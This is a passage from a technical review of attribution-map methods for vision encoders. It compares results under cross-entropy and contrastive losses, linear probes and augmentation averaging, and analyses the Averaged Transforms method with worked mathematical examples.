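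Neither of these losses produces class scores. Arrighi and colleagues therefore froze each trained encoder, added a linear classifier and computed Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class. The results below are for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-S50, a set of about 67,000 pictures in 50 classes. SSIM measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
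|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 89.2% | 85.9% | 82.6% |
| Pixel flipping: area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| SSIM of maps before and after adding slight noise (higher is better) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| SSIM of maps for the predicted class and another class (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Entropy of the map (lower means more compact) | 10.20 | 9.70 | 10.07 |

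Supervised contrastive training gave better results than cross-entropy on deletion, noise and compactness, but its maps for different classes resembled each other more, so they were less class-specific. Both models' maps covered the objects about equally well. The highest point lay on the object in 85% of the contrastive maps and 84% of the cross-entropy maps. Arrighi and colleagues considered these coverage results too noisy to rank the losses.

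The experiment doesn't show that invariance caused the improvement, because the loss and the augmentation changed together. On ImageNet-S50, the cross-entropy networks were trained with crops and flips, while the supervised contrastive networks also had strong colour jitter, greyscale conversion and blur. Either the new loss or the stronger augmentation could have improved the maps. If the stronger augmentation harmed them, the harm was smaller than the gains from the other changes.

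The triplet results give reason to doubt that contrastive training improves attribution maps in general. On ImageNet-S50, the triplet networks did slightly worse than the cross-entropy networks on deletion and about the same under noise. If the triplet networks had the same strong augmentation as the supervised contrastive networks, their results would also partly separate the effect of augmentation from that of the loss, but the paper describes the augmentation only for the other two losses.

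Accuracy also differed, but the CIFAR-10 results make this a less likely explanation. On that dataset, the supervised contrastive networks were only half a point less accurate than the cross-entropy networks (94.8% against 95.3%), and their deletion area was still lower (0.27 against 0.37). However, they had also trained for longer, with 500 passes through the data instead of 200.

Raw deletion areas are hard to compare between models. If two networks lose confidence at the same relative rate as pixels disappear, but one starts at a probability of 0.9 and the other at 0.6, the second has an area one third smaller even if its map is no better. Tětková and Hansen avoid this by dividing each probability by the probability for the intact photograph. They also show results for deleting pixels in random order, which indicates how much of the fall would occur with an uninformative map. Arrighi and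 colleagues report the area without this correction or a random baseline.

Arrighi and colleagues themselves warn that the cross-entropy maps may not be less faithful. They think contrastive models may handle pictures with missing pixels more reliably, so the deletion test may work better on them.

The added classifier also complicates the comparison, because a Grad-CAM map depends on the classifier's weights. Eigen-CAM, the study's second method, doesn't use those weights. It shows the strongest shared pattern in the encoder's late feature maps. Supervised contrastive training still had the better deletion area with Eigen-CAM (0.13 against 0.18), which suggests that the classifier's effect on the map doesn't fully explain the difference. However, the deletion test itself uses the classifier's probabilities.

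### How the classification layer changes the map

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the added classifier. They froze networks pre-trained with MoCo-v2, BYOL, DINO, CLIP or ordinary labels, and trained two linear classifiers, or *probes*, on each network, one with cross-entropy and one with binary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy makes the classes share a total probability of 1, whereas binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

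They tested the maps on grids of pictures from different classes. For each class, they measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the correct picture. A map that spread its scores evenly over a grid of four would get 25%. With LRP on ResNet-50 networks, the change of loss made a large difference:

| Pre-training | Cross-entropy probe | Binary cross-entropy probe |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 50% | 80% |
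| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

The first three networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, so better classification can't explain the improvement. A network pre-trained with labels also improved, from 9% to 32%, and its accuracy barely changed.

The cause is a freedom in the cross-entropy loss. Let $h$ be the encoder's output and $w_c$ the weights for class $c$. Adding the same vector $\Delta$ to the weights of every class gives

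$$(w_c + \Delta)^{\top}h = w_c^{\top}h + \Delta^{\top}h$$

Every class score rises by the same amount, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same, but each feature's contribution to a class score changes.

Suppose a picture has a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and an encoder has one feature for each animal, both equal to 1. With weights $(2, 0)$ for "dog" and $(0, 2)$ for "cat", the whole dog score comes from the dog. Adding $(0, 3)$ to both weight vectors gives $(2, 3)$ and $(0, 5)$. Both scores rise from 2 to 5 and the probabilities stay at one half, but only 40% of the dog score now comes from the dog.

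Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom. On a picture of the cat alone, the shifted weights give "dog" a score of 3, or a probability of 95%, which the loss penalises heavily. Gairola and colleagues also built two probes that made identical predictions on a real network. The probes' LRP maps scored 65.7% and 11.9% on the grid test.

Both maps can be correct, because the two probes give the same probabilities but different raw scores, and each map explains its own probe's raw score. A gradient of the probability would be identical for both probes.

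Similarly, SimCLR's loss doesn't change if a view's cosine similarity to every other view rises by the same amount, as far as the cosine's range allows. A high similarity can therefore partly reflect features that the image shares with almost all images, and an attribution map of the raw similarity score may credit those features. This follows from the loss formula, but Gairola and colleagues didn't test it, since they explained class scores rather than similarity scores.

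They conclude that training the classification layer affects the maps much more than the pre-training scheme does. Their results support the narrower claim that no pre-training scheme was best throughout, although the choice could matter a great deal for a particular attribution method. With LRP and binary cross-entropy, scores ranged from 32% for the network pre-trained with labels to 92% for DINO. That 60-point gap is larger than the biggest LRP gain from changing the loss, which was 40 points. But the ranking of the schemes depends on the attribution method. DINO scored higher than BYOL with LRP (92% to 66%) but lower with Integrated Gradients (70% to 83%).

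Their results for Vision Transformers allow a more direct comparison with supervised pre-training. Using an attribution method designed for such networks and binary cross-entropy probes, they measured grid scores of 52% for MoCo v3, 50% for supervised training and 43% for DINO. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method with strong augmentation, yet its maps located the classes about as well as the supervised network's.

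On standard self-supervised ResNet-50 networks, binary cross-entropy had no consistent advantage for Input × Gradient or Grad-CAM. In deletion tests on standard networks, it consistently improved only LRP. Ordinary probes with two or three layers often lowered the grid score on ImageNet, but probes built from *B-cos* layers, which give more weight to inputs that align with their weights, usually raised it. With Integrated Gradients on MoCo-v2, a three-layer B-cos probe raised the score from 69% to 83%.

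Given these results, the weaker class separation that Arrighi and colleagues found in contrastive maps could come from the added classifier instead of the encoder. The grid test is also a limited measure of faithfulness, because it checks whether attribution lands on the expected picture but not how the output depends on the highlighted pixels.

### Changing only the augmentation

The work closest to a controlled test of augmentation strength used supervised training. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) trained 522 small Vision Transformers on ImageNet with different crop settings and training lengths, using three random seeds per setting. In the main experiments, the smallest crop allowed ranged from 2.5% to 25% of the image, a range that includes the limits used in SimCLR (8%) and SimSiam (20%).

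After 30 passes through the data, raising the crop limit from 2.5% to 25% increased the models' accuracy from 67.1% to 69.7%, but after 300 passes it lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 78.9%. Chou found that the crop setting didn't affect how sparse the attribution maps were. Longer training made the maps sparser regardless of the crop setting.

This is good evidence that crop strength alone doesn't spread attribution over more of the image in a supervised transformer. It doesn't show whether the maps remain faithful, because a sparse map can concentrate on the wrong pixels. The effect of training length also matters for interpreting Arrighi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, because the contrastive networks trained for longer and had more compact maps.

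However, Tětková and Hansen cite a 2023 study of augmentations that mix several training images, in which Won, Bae and Kim found that the choice of augmentation does affect interpretability. Mixing images is different from making a network tolerate crops or new colours, though, so the finding has limited bearing on contrastive invariance.

None of these experiments varies only the augmentation strength in a contrastive model. Such a test would need several encoders per setting, all trained with the same architecture, images, loss and training length. It would measure how invariant each encoder became, then compute attribution maps of the similarity score for the same image pairs. To allow for differences between models, it would compare every map with a random ordering of pixels on the same encoder. It would also need separate measurements before and after the projection head, because much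 of the invariance is in the head.

Ericsson and Gouk's three MoCo-v2 networks would be useful for a first test. They share an architecture and a loss but differ in their augmentations, and their invariance to colour, blur and crops is already known. If invariance training makes gradient maps less faithful, then under colour changes and blur, the maps from the network trained on those changes should beat random pixel order by less than the maps from the network trained only on crops and flips.

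## What averaging over transformations computes

Computing an attribution map for many transformed versions of an image and averaging the results can make an unstable map more stable. If the transformations form a finite group, the average can be exactly invariant or equivariant, but most contrastive augmentations don't form one. Averaging gradients also changes what the map explains, because the averaged map is the gradient of the model's average score over the transformed images.

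### Averaging over a whole group

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that averaging can make any explanation invariant. For a finite group $\mathcal{G}$ and an explanation $e$, they define

$$e_{\mathrm{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{G}} e(Mx)$$

Replacing $x$ with $Nx$, where $N$ is any member of the group, changes the terms of the sum to $e(MNx)$. As $M$ runs through the group, $MN$ also takes every value in the group exactly once, since multiplying by $N^{-1}$ recovers $M$. The sum therefore contains the same terms in a different order, so $e_{\mathrm{inv}}(Nx) = e_{\mathrm{inv}}(x)$.

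The proof uses no property of the model, so the average is invariant even for a model whose output changes with every flip. For such a model, the average hides a real difference in how the model treats an image and its flip, which is why Crabbé and van der Schaar limit the requirement to invariant models. They prefer explanations that are invariant by design, and interpret the average as a single explanation for a whole class of equivalent inputs.

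They tested the result on explanations that indicate whether a concept is present, using heartbeat recordings and FashionMNIST clothing pictures under wrap-around shifts. Averaging over more randomly chosen shifts steadily raised the invariance score, which reached 1 when the average included every shift in the group (100 for the clothing pictures). The score rose faster for concept classifiers with curved boundaries than for linear ones. Each additional shift requires computing another explanation, so they recommend stopping once the invariance is sufficient.

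### Undoing the transformation before averaging

Pixel maps should move with the image, so this average is unsuitable for them. Suppose a two-pixel image has the map $(1, 0)$ and its flipped copy has the map $(0, 1)$. Their average is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which loses the location. Averaging an equivariant map over all wrap-around shifts always gives a uniform map, because each score lands on every position once.

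Flipping the second map back before averaging gives $(1, 0)$ twice, and the average keeps the location. The general formula is

$$\bar{e}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{G}} M^{-1}e(Mx)$$

To show that it is equivariant, replace $x$ with $Nx$ and write $K = MN$, so that $M^{-1} = NK^{-1}$:

$$\bar{e}(Nx) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{K \in \mathcal{G}} NK^{-1}e(Kx) = N\bar{e}(x)$$

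*Equivariance via Minimal Frame Averaging for More Symmetries and Efficiency* (2024) describes this construction, group averaging, as a way to make an arbitrary function equivariant. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) proves that a smaller set of transformations can be enough if a *frame* selects them. A frame is a rule that selects transformations based on the image, and its selection changes consistently when the image is transformed. For flips, a program could flip each photograph if its brighter half is on the right, compute one map, and then undo any flip. A photograph and its mirror image would go through the same computation, so their maps would be exact mirror images.

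According to *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026), unweighted frame averaging can make a continuous function discontinuous. For example, if the orientation depends on which half of a photograph is brighter, and the halves are almost equally bright, changing one pixel can reverse the orientation and change the attribution map abruptly.

Hedlin, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Keypoints from Pretrained Diffusion Models*, locate landmarks using attention maps, which show how strongly an image-generating network connects each position with a text token. They rotate the image by up to 15°, shift it by up to a quarter of its width and enlarge it by up to 20%, then transform each map back so that the maps align before they average them. *Saliency Map Based Data Augmentation* (2022) aligns maps the same way during training to measure how much a transformed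 image's map differs from the original image's map.

### Where the proof fails for contrastive augmentations

Both proofs require that every transformation has an inverse and that any two transformations in the set combine into another member of the set. Hedlin and colleagues' rotations break the second condition, because two rotations of 10° make one of 20°, which is outside their set.

Greyscale conversion has no inverse, so averaging over an image and its greyscale version need not give the same map for a photograph and its grey copy. Suppose a red flower scores 0.8 in the photograph's map and 0.2 in the grey copy's map. The photograph's average is $(0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5$. The grey copy doesn't change when converted again, so its average is 0.2. Computing the map only after greyscale conversion would give 0.2 for both, but the map would not show any response the model has to colour.

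Brightness jitter has an inverse, but training programs limit its strength. SimCLR multiplies brightness by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8. Applied to a copy that is already 1.5 times as bright, these factors give 0.3 to 2.7 times the original brightness, so averaging over jittered versions covers a different brightness range for the copy than for the original. If a pixel's score is 1 in every version darker than the original and 0 in every brighter one, its average is 0.50 for the original and 0.29 for the copy.

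A frame would avoid this mismatch. If a program first rescales every photograph to the same average brightness, the original and the copy give the same map, as long as no pixel values have been cut off at white. The map then describes the model's behaviour on the rescaled photograph. Brightness factors form a group that has no uniform average, but *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* notes that finite frames work even for such groups.

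### Crops and coverage

A crop has no inverse either, but a program can place the crop's attribution map at its original position in the full image and leave the other pixels empty. An unweighted average of these maps favours the centre, because crops cover it more often. If square crops are half as wide as the image and their positions are uniformly random, every crop covers the central point, but only 4% cover a point that is a tenth of the image's width from two adjacent edges.

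The usual correction is to divide each pixel's total by the number of crops that covered it:

$$\bar{e}_p(x) = \frac{\sum_k c_k(p)\, e_k(p)}{\sum_k c_k(p)}$$

Here $e_k(p)$ is the score for pixel $p$ from crop $k$'s map, once that map is placed back in the full image, and $c_k(p)$ is 1 if the crop covers the pixel and 0 otherwise. For example, a strip of three pixels might have two crops, one covering the left two pixels and the other the right two. If each crop's map is $(1, 1)$, the plain average is $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$. Dividing each pixel's summed score by the number of crops that cover it instead gives $(1, 1, 1)$.

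The correction doesn't make the scores from different crops comparable, because a pixel's importance depends on what else the crop includes. Pixels near the border also have noisier averages because fewer crops cover them.

### The gradient of an average score

Gradients have a simpler rule that doesn't require a group. Let $T_1, \ldots, T_n$ be differentiable transformations, and let $\bar{F}$ be the average score over the transformed images:

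$$\bar{F}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} F(T_k(x))$$

By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\bar{F}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} J_k^{\top}\,\nabla F(T_k(x))$$

where $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of $T_k(x)$ with respect to the pixels of $x$. The average of gradients taken through the transformations is therefore exactly the gradient of the average score.

The backward pass also performs the alignment. For a flip, $J_k^{\top}$ is the inverse flip, so the formula agrees with the aligned average. For a crop, $J_k^{\top}$ returns the gradient to the region that was cropped out and puts zeros elsewhere. The formula also handles greyscale conversion, which has no inverse, because it needs only the conversion's derivatives.

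The gradient doesn't divide by coverage. In the three-pixel strip, suppose the score of each crop is the sum of its pixel values. The average score is

$$\bar{F}(x) = \frac{(x_1 + x_2) + (x_2 + x_3)}{2}$$

and its gradient is $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$. The middle pixel really does have twice as much effect on the average score. Dividing by coverage instead measures how much a pixel matters in the crops that show it.

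Averaging gradients over views gives the gradient of the average score only if the gradients keep their signs. If a pixel's derivatives in two views are 1 and −1, their average is 0, but a program that takes absolute values before averaging gets 1.

For an exactly invariant model, the average score equals the original score, so the averaging that Sammani and colleagues proposed can't change the gradient map.

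### Explaining a smoothed model

SmoothGrad follows the same rule with $T_k(x) = x + \epsilon_k$. Adding noise shifts the pixel values without rescaling them, so $J_k$ is the identity matrix and SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the score averaged over noisy images.

A score with one input shows why this can be useful:

$$F(x) = x + 0.01\sin(500x)$$

The ripple is tiny, but it makes the slope vary between −4 and 6. Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies the ripple by $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004, so the smoothed score's slope is almost exactly 1 everywhere. If $x$ increases by 0.1, the original score rises by between 0.08 and 0.12. The smoothed slope predicts a rise of 0.1, while the original slope can predict a change between a fall of 0.4 and a rise of 0.6. For changes large enough to see, the gradient of the smoothed score can describe the original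 model better than the model's own gradient.

The objection to mapping the averaged score is that users normally run the original model. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) found that averaging a classifier's predictions over transformed copies of an image can turn many correct predictions into incorrect ones, even when it improves overall accuracy. For those images, a map of the averaged score explains a system that gives a different answer from the original classifier. Averaging could similarly change which photograph a contrastive model ranks as most similar.

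Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) note in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that averaging over augmented copies is common in medical imaging. If a hospital's system averages its scores in this way, the correct gradient of that system is the averaged gradient, not the gradient for the unaltered image alone.

When the system doesn't average, the choice depends on whether the user wants the features that matter across views or the local response to one photograph. Comparing $\bar{F}(x)$ with $F(x)$ is a useful check, because a large gap means the map explains a different score. A small gap is less informative, because the slopes can still differ greatly, as they do with the ripple.

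### Random noise and systematic error

Averaging is often described as noise removal, but it only removes errors that vary between maps. Suppose a pixel's score in map $k$ is $a + b + \eta_k$, where $a$ is the value the user wants, $b$ is an error common to all the maps, and $\eta_k$ is independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of an average over $m$ maps is

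$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

With $b = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the error falls from 1.09 for one map to 0.13 for 25 and 0.10 for 100. It never falls below 0.09, however many maps the program averages.

Multiplying the brightness leaves a black pixel black, so its Input × Gradient score is zero in every version and averaging can't correct it. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals in every map, so a systematic error remains after averaging. Averaging also can't turn a gradient of cosine similarity into a map of what two images already share.

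The $\sigma^2/m$ term also assumes that the maps are independent. Maps made at neighbouring augmentation strengths may be very similar. If every pair of maps has a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten of them reduces the variance to 55% of a single map's, compared with 10% for independent maps.

### How quickly averaged maps settle

Binder and colleagues analysed how the average of LRP maps converges under random colour changes or added noise. These changes don't move pixels, so the maps need no alignment. Binder and colleagues show that the deviation of the average of $m$ maps from its expected value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, as it does for gradients, so halving the deviation takes four times as many maps.

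The number of maps also depends on the range $R$ of possible scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, a pixel's average is within $t$ of its expected value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{R^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For $R = 1$, $t = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this requires 185 maps.

For a gradient, the bound on $R$ grows with the size of the network's weights. For LRP-β, a variant that controls the balance between positive and negative contributions with a constant $\beta$, the bound doesn't depend on the weights. With $n$ layers, it is

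$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \beta = 0 \\ 2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1} & \text{if } \beta > 0 \end{cases}$$

Binder and colleagues consider this independence their method's main theoretical advantage over gradients, but the bound is too loose to guide practice. With 50 layers and $\beta = 1$, $R$ is about $10^{30}$. With $\beta = 0$, the scores are non-negative and sum to at most 1, so the average score in a 224 × 224 image is at most 0.00002 per pixel. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the ranking of ordinary pixels from a guarantee that each score is within 0.1 of its expected value.

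Their experiments, which are more informative, used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and three networks: a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet-V2-S and a Swin-V2-Tiny transformer. For each image, they made two separate averages of $m$ maps and measured the distance between them. The table gives the median distance for squared gradients divided by the median for LRP-β, on ResNet-50 with colour changes. A value above 1 means that the two averages differed more for squared gradients than for LRP-β.

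| Maps per average | Raw maps, β = 0 | Raw maps, β = 1 | Normalised, β = 0 | Normalised, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,247 | 193 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 1,509 | 234 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1,796 | 279 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Most of the raw difference comes from the scale of the scores. After Binder and colleagues rescaled each average to length 1, the LRP average still settled faster in most comparisons, but by a much smaller factor.

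The ratios in the table rise with $m$, which means the two methods converge at different rates. This is probably because squaring the gradients occasionally produces very large values, which slow the convergence of their averages. The raw ratio of Input × Gradient without squaring to LRP with $\beta = 0$ stayed nearly constant, at 819, 836 and 835.

These distances measure how repeatable an average is, not how faithful.

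### What different methods average over

SmoothGrad, Augmented Grad-CAM and CAMERAS all combine information from several versions of an image, but they differ in which versions they use and what they combine.

| Method | Versions of the image | Alignment | What it combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | random noise added | none needed | gradients, by averaging |
| Augmented Grad-CAM | rotated and shifted copies | part of the reconstruction | Grad-CAM maps, by fitting one detailed map |
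| CAMERAS | enlarged copies | resized to the original size | activations and gradients, averaged separately |

CAMERAS (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021), a method designed for classifiers, enlarges a 224 × 224 image in up to seven steps, to about 1,000 pixels on each side. It resizes the last convolutional layer's activations and gradients from each step to the original image size, then averages the activations and gradients separately across steps. It then multiplies the two averages position by position, adds up the channels and sets negative values to zero.

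CAMERAS multiplies averaged activations by averaged gradients, which generally does not give the average of the attribution maps. For example, if the activations at one position are 1 and 3 at two sizes and the gradients are 3 and 1, the average product is 3, but the product of the averages is 4. It also skips any size at which the predicted class changes. This keeps the map from mixing evidence for different predictions, but it also hides the model's sensitivity to size.

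Morbidelli, Carrera and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Grad-CAM*, tested aligned averaging directly. They used a VGG-16 classifier and 100 versions of each image, the original and 99 copies rotated by up to 30° and shifted by up to 10 pixels. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, and the network is not perfectly invariant to these changes, so each version can add some detail. Their method looks for a single detailed map $h$ that would reproduce all the coarse maps $g_l$:

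$$\min_h\; \frac12\sum_l \|DA_lh - g_l\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(h) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|h\|^2$$

$A_l$ applies the rotation and shift of copy $l$, and $D$ reduces the result to the coarse grid. The other two terms penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, with weight $\lambda$, and large scores, with weight $\mu$.

Morbidelli and colleagues compared this reconstruction with simpler ways of combining the maps. They drew a box around the largest highlighted region and checked it against the labelled object. The top-1 localisation error on ImageNet was 59.1% for a single Grad-CAM map, 59.6% for the aligned average, 58.2% for the maximum at each pixel, and 57.3% for the reconstruction. Averaging therefore did not improve localisation, even with correct alignment. The test measures how well a map outlines an object, so it cannot establish whether averaging made the maps more faithful.

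## Averaged Transforms step by step

Colour jitter and blur can be applied at many strengths, so anyone comparing a photograph with its blurred copy has to choose how much to blur it. Sammani and colleagues argue that a map computed at one strength may mark the wrong regions, so their method averages over a range of strengths. Outside training, too, there is often no natural strength to choose. For example, they point out that medical institutions and devices can render the same biomedical image with different brightness and saturation.

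They recommend Averaged Transforms for understanding how augmentation and invariance affect the similarity score. To find the main causes of a high score, they recommend occlusion or maps of the network's activations instead.

### The algorithm

The method takes two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one transformation, which it divides into strengths $t^1, \ldots, t^Z$ from weakest to strongest. It applies each strength to the second image, giving $x_2^z = t^z(x_2)$, and leaves the first image alone. For every strength it computes the similarity $s(x_1, x_2^z)$ and differentiates it with respect to the pixels of both images. It then averages the gradients for each image and multiplies the averages by pixel values:

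$$M_1 = x_1 \odot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial s(x_1, x_2^z)}{\partial x_1}, \qquad M_2 = x_2^Z \odot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial s(x_1, x_2^z)}{\partial x_2^z}$$

The second formula follows the released code, which differentiates with respect to the altered picture and multiplies by its strongest version.

We can work through these steps with the two-pixel encoder that only rescales an image to length 1. Let both images be $(3, 1)$, and let the transformation lower the contrast around the average value of 2.

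| Strength | Altered second image | Similarity | Gradient, first image | Gradient, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.976 | (−0.022, 0.065) | (0.038, −0.064) |
| Full | (2, 2) | 0.894 | (−0.045, 0.134) | (0.112, −0.112) |
| Average | | | (−0.033, 0.100) | (0.075, −0.088) |

Multiplying by the pixels gives $(-0.100, 0.100)$ for the first image and $(0.150, -0.176)$ for the second. The first map shows that the images would match better if pixel 1 of the original were darker and pixel 2 brighter, meaning that its contrast were also lowered. The second map shows that restoring the altered copy's contrast would also help.

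Sammani and colleagues offer two optional additions. The first adds random noise, as in SmoothGrad, so the program compares $x_1$ with $x_2^z + \epsilon^z$. The second replaces the ordinary backward pass with Guided Backpropagation. Their web demo turns both on by default and also blurs the finished map, so users see the plain average gradient only if they change the settings.

### The blending shortcut

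Computing a separate jitter or blur for every strength is unnecessary in practice, because the program transforms the second image once, at full strength, and mixes the result with the first image:

$$b_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,x_1 + \lambda\,t(x_2)$$

The share $\lambda$ rises in steps of 0.1. The mixture takes the place of $x_2^z$ in the algorithm, while $x_1$ stays intact.

In the demo's code, $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from the same photograph. The demo lets a user load two different pictures, but it passes only the first to Averaged Transforms and alters it to create the second input. The shortcut depends on this, because if $x_1$ and $x_2$ showed two different dogs, mixing them would overlay one dog on the other, even if the transformation only changed the colours. For different photographs, a program would have to mix $x_2$ with $t(x_2)$ instead.

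The code averages over nine mixtures, with $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9. It leaves out $\lambda = 0$, where the photograph would be compared with itself and the gradient would be zero. It also leaves out $\lambda = 1$, the fully transformed picture. Averaged Transforms therefore takes nine backward passes, compared with 50 for the code's version of SmoothGrad, and Sammani and colleagues found it more than five times as fast.

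The code adds noise only to the mixtures, drawing one random sample for each except the last. It sets the standard deviation of the noise to 0.15 divided by the pixel range, whereas SmoothGrad recommends a share of the range, which would mean multiplying 0.15 by the range. The two agree if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For an encoder whose inputs span a range of 4, the code's noise would be about 1% of the range instead of 15%.

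### When a mixture is a real intermediate strength

For brightness, the shortcut is exact. If the full transformation multiplies every pixel by $c$, then

$$(1-\lambda)x + \lambda c x = \big(1 + \lambda(c-1)\big)x$$

which is the same photograph with a milder brightness change. Contrast and saturation work in the same way, because each moves the pixel values in a straight line away from the original. Greyscale conversion normally has no strengths at all, but it is a saturation change with a factor of zero, so mixing creates the missing steps between the colour and grey versions.

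The equality fails where brightening would push a pixel past white. Multiplying a pixel of 0.8 by 1.8 gives 1.44, which the program cuts off at 1. The half-and-half mixture of the original and brightened pixels is then 0.9, whereas applying half the brightness change, a factor of 1.4, gives 1.12, which is also cut off at 1.

Other transformations fit less well.

| Full transformation | Half-and-half mixture | Half-strength transformation |
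|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 0.2 | brightness × 0.6 | the same |
| Saturation × 0.2 | saturation × 0.6 | the same |
| Greyscale conversion | half the original saturation | the same |
| Hue turned by 72°, for a pure red pixel | (0.9, 0.5, 0), a slightly dark orange | (1, 0.6, 0), a bright orange |
| Blur with standard deviation 2 | the finest stripes keep half their contrast | the finest stripes keep less than 2% |
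| Solarisation | every inverted area turns flat grey | only the brightest areas are inverted |
| Rotation by 90° | an upright and a sideways picture overlaid | one picture tilted by 45° |
| Crop to a dog's head | an enlarged head laid over the whole dog | a wider crop |

For hue, the error is small at the strengths SimCLR uses. The blur mixture is a poorer substitute because it looks like a sharp photograph with a soft glow, so an encoder that responds to fine edges can still detect them. Solarisation, which Barlow Twins uses in training, inverts pixel values above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a bright pixel $x$ becomes $1-x$, and the two values always average to 0.5. The detail in bright areas therefore disappears halfway along the path and returns in negative.

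Rotations and crops produce double exposures. The encoder was not trained on such images as augmented views, so the similarity it computes for them is not evidence of how invariant it is to a small rotation or a mild crop. Sammani and colleagues also apply Averaged Transforms to rotations and flips, but the demo offers only colour jitter, blur, greyscale conversion, solarisation and a combination of changes. For rotation, a program can avoid the problem by rotating the photograph by 9°, 18° and so on, which requires one transformation per step. This doesn't work for flips, because they have no intermediate strengths.

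Colour jitter usually changes several settings at once. If the full jitter halves both brightness and contrast, an equal mixture of the original and the jittered copy has 75% of the original brightness and 83% of the contrast, instead of 75% of each. This is still an ordinary jittered photograph, so the mismatch does little harm. A greater limitation is that the shortcut covers only the line between the original and one altered copy, so if that copy is darker, none of the mixtures is brighter than the original. SimCLR's training includes both brighter and darker copies, along with every combination of contrast, saturation and hue within its limits.

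### What the average does to the first map

The second image changes at every step, so its map averages gradients taken at different points, as SmoothGrad does. Because the first image never changes, its map's average is much simpler.

Let $u(x)$ again be the output vector rescaled to length 1, and let $J$ be the matrix of its derivatives at $x_1$. The gradient of the similarity with respect to $x_1$ is $J^{\top}u(x_2^z)$. Since $J$ is the same at every strength, the average gradient is

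$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z} J^{\top}u(x_2^z) = J^{\top}\bar{u}, \qquad \bar{u} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z} u(x_2^z)$$

Averaged Transforms therefore computes an ordinary gradient map for the first image against $\bar{u}$, the average output vector of the altered copies. A program could find $\bar{u}$ with forward passes alone and then run a single backward pass.

If the encoder has erratic local slopes at $x_1$, these are in $J$, and no number of augmentation strengths will smooth them out. Adding noise to the mixtures doesn't help with this either, because the noise affects only $\bar{u}$. The demo's SmoothGrad, by contrast, adds noise to both images and so does average over different slopes around the first. (Guided Backpropagation modifies the backward pass, so the formula with $\bar{u}$ holds only for ordinary gradients.)

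Strong versions of the second image count for more in the average. Suppose the output vector turns 3° further from $u(x_1)$ with every step, reaching 27° at the ninth. Each gradient's length is proportional to the sine of the angle at that step, so the last gradient is almost nine times as long as the first, and the three strongest mixtures supply 53% of the total length.

If the vector also keeps turning in one plane, all nine gradients point in the same direction, so the pixels of the first image rank the same at every strength and in the average. The average can differ from a single-strength map in more than scale only if the output moves in a different direction as the augmentation gets stronger. For example, a light blur might mainly weaken the encoder's response to fur, and a heavier blur its response to the dog's outline.

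### Comparison with Integrated Gradients

The shortcut closely resembles Integrated Gradients, and the demo labels its result "Integrated Transform". Both collect derivatives along a straight line between two pictures. If Integrated Gradients uses the original photograph $x_1$ as its baseline instead of a black image, and the similarity to $x_1$ as its target, its path is the same as the one for the second image in Averaged Transforms.

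This path avoids a weakness of the black baseline, where much of the change in similarity can happen among nearly black images. Mixtures of a photograph and its recoloured copy mostly look like the encoder's training images.

The methods differ in what they multiply the average gradient by. For the same photograph before and after the transformation, the two formulas are

$$\mathrm{IG} = \big(t(x_1) - x_1\big) \odot \bar{g}, \qquad M_2 = t(x_1) \odot \bar{g}$$

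where $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient along the line. Integrated Gradients multiplies it by the change in each pixel, and Averaged Transforms by the pixel itself.

With many small steps instead of two, $\bar{g}$ in the contrast example is $(0.044, -0.061)$. The pixels change by $(-1, 1)$, so Integrated Gradients gives $(-0.044, -0.061)$. Both scores are negative, so both pixel changes contributed to the fall in similarity, and they sum to −0.106, the change from 1 to 0.894. Averaged Transforms multiplies $\bar{g}$ by $(2, 2)$ instead and gives $(0.089, -0.122)$. These scores sum to −0.034, which is neither the similarity nor its change.

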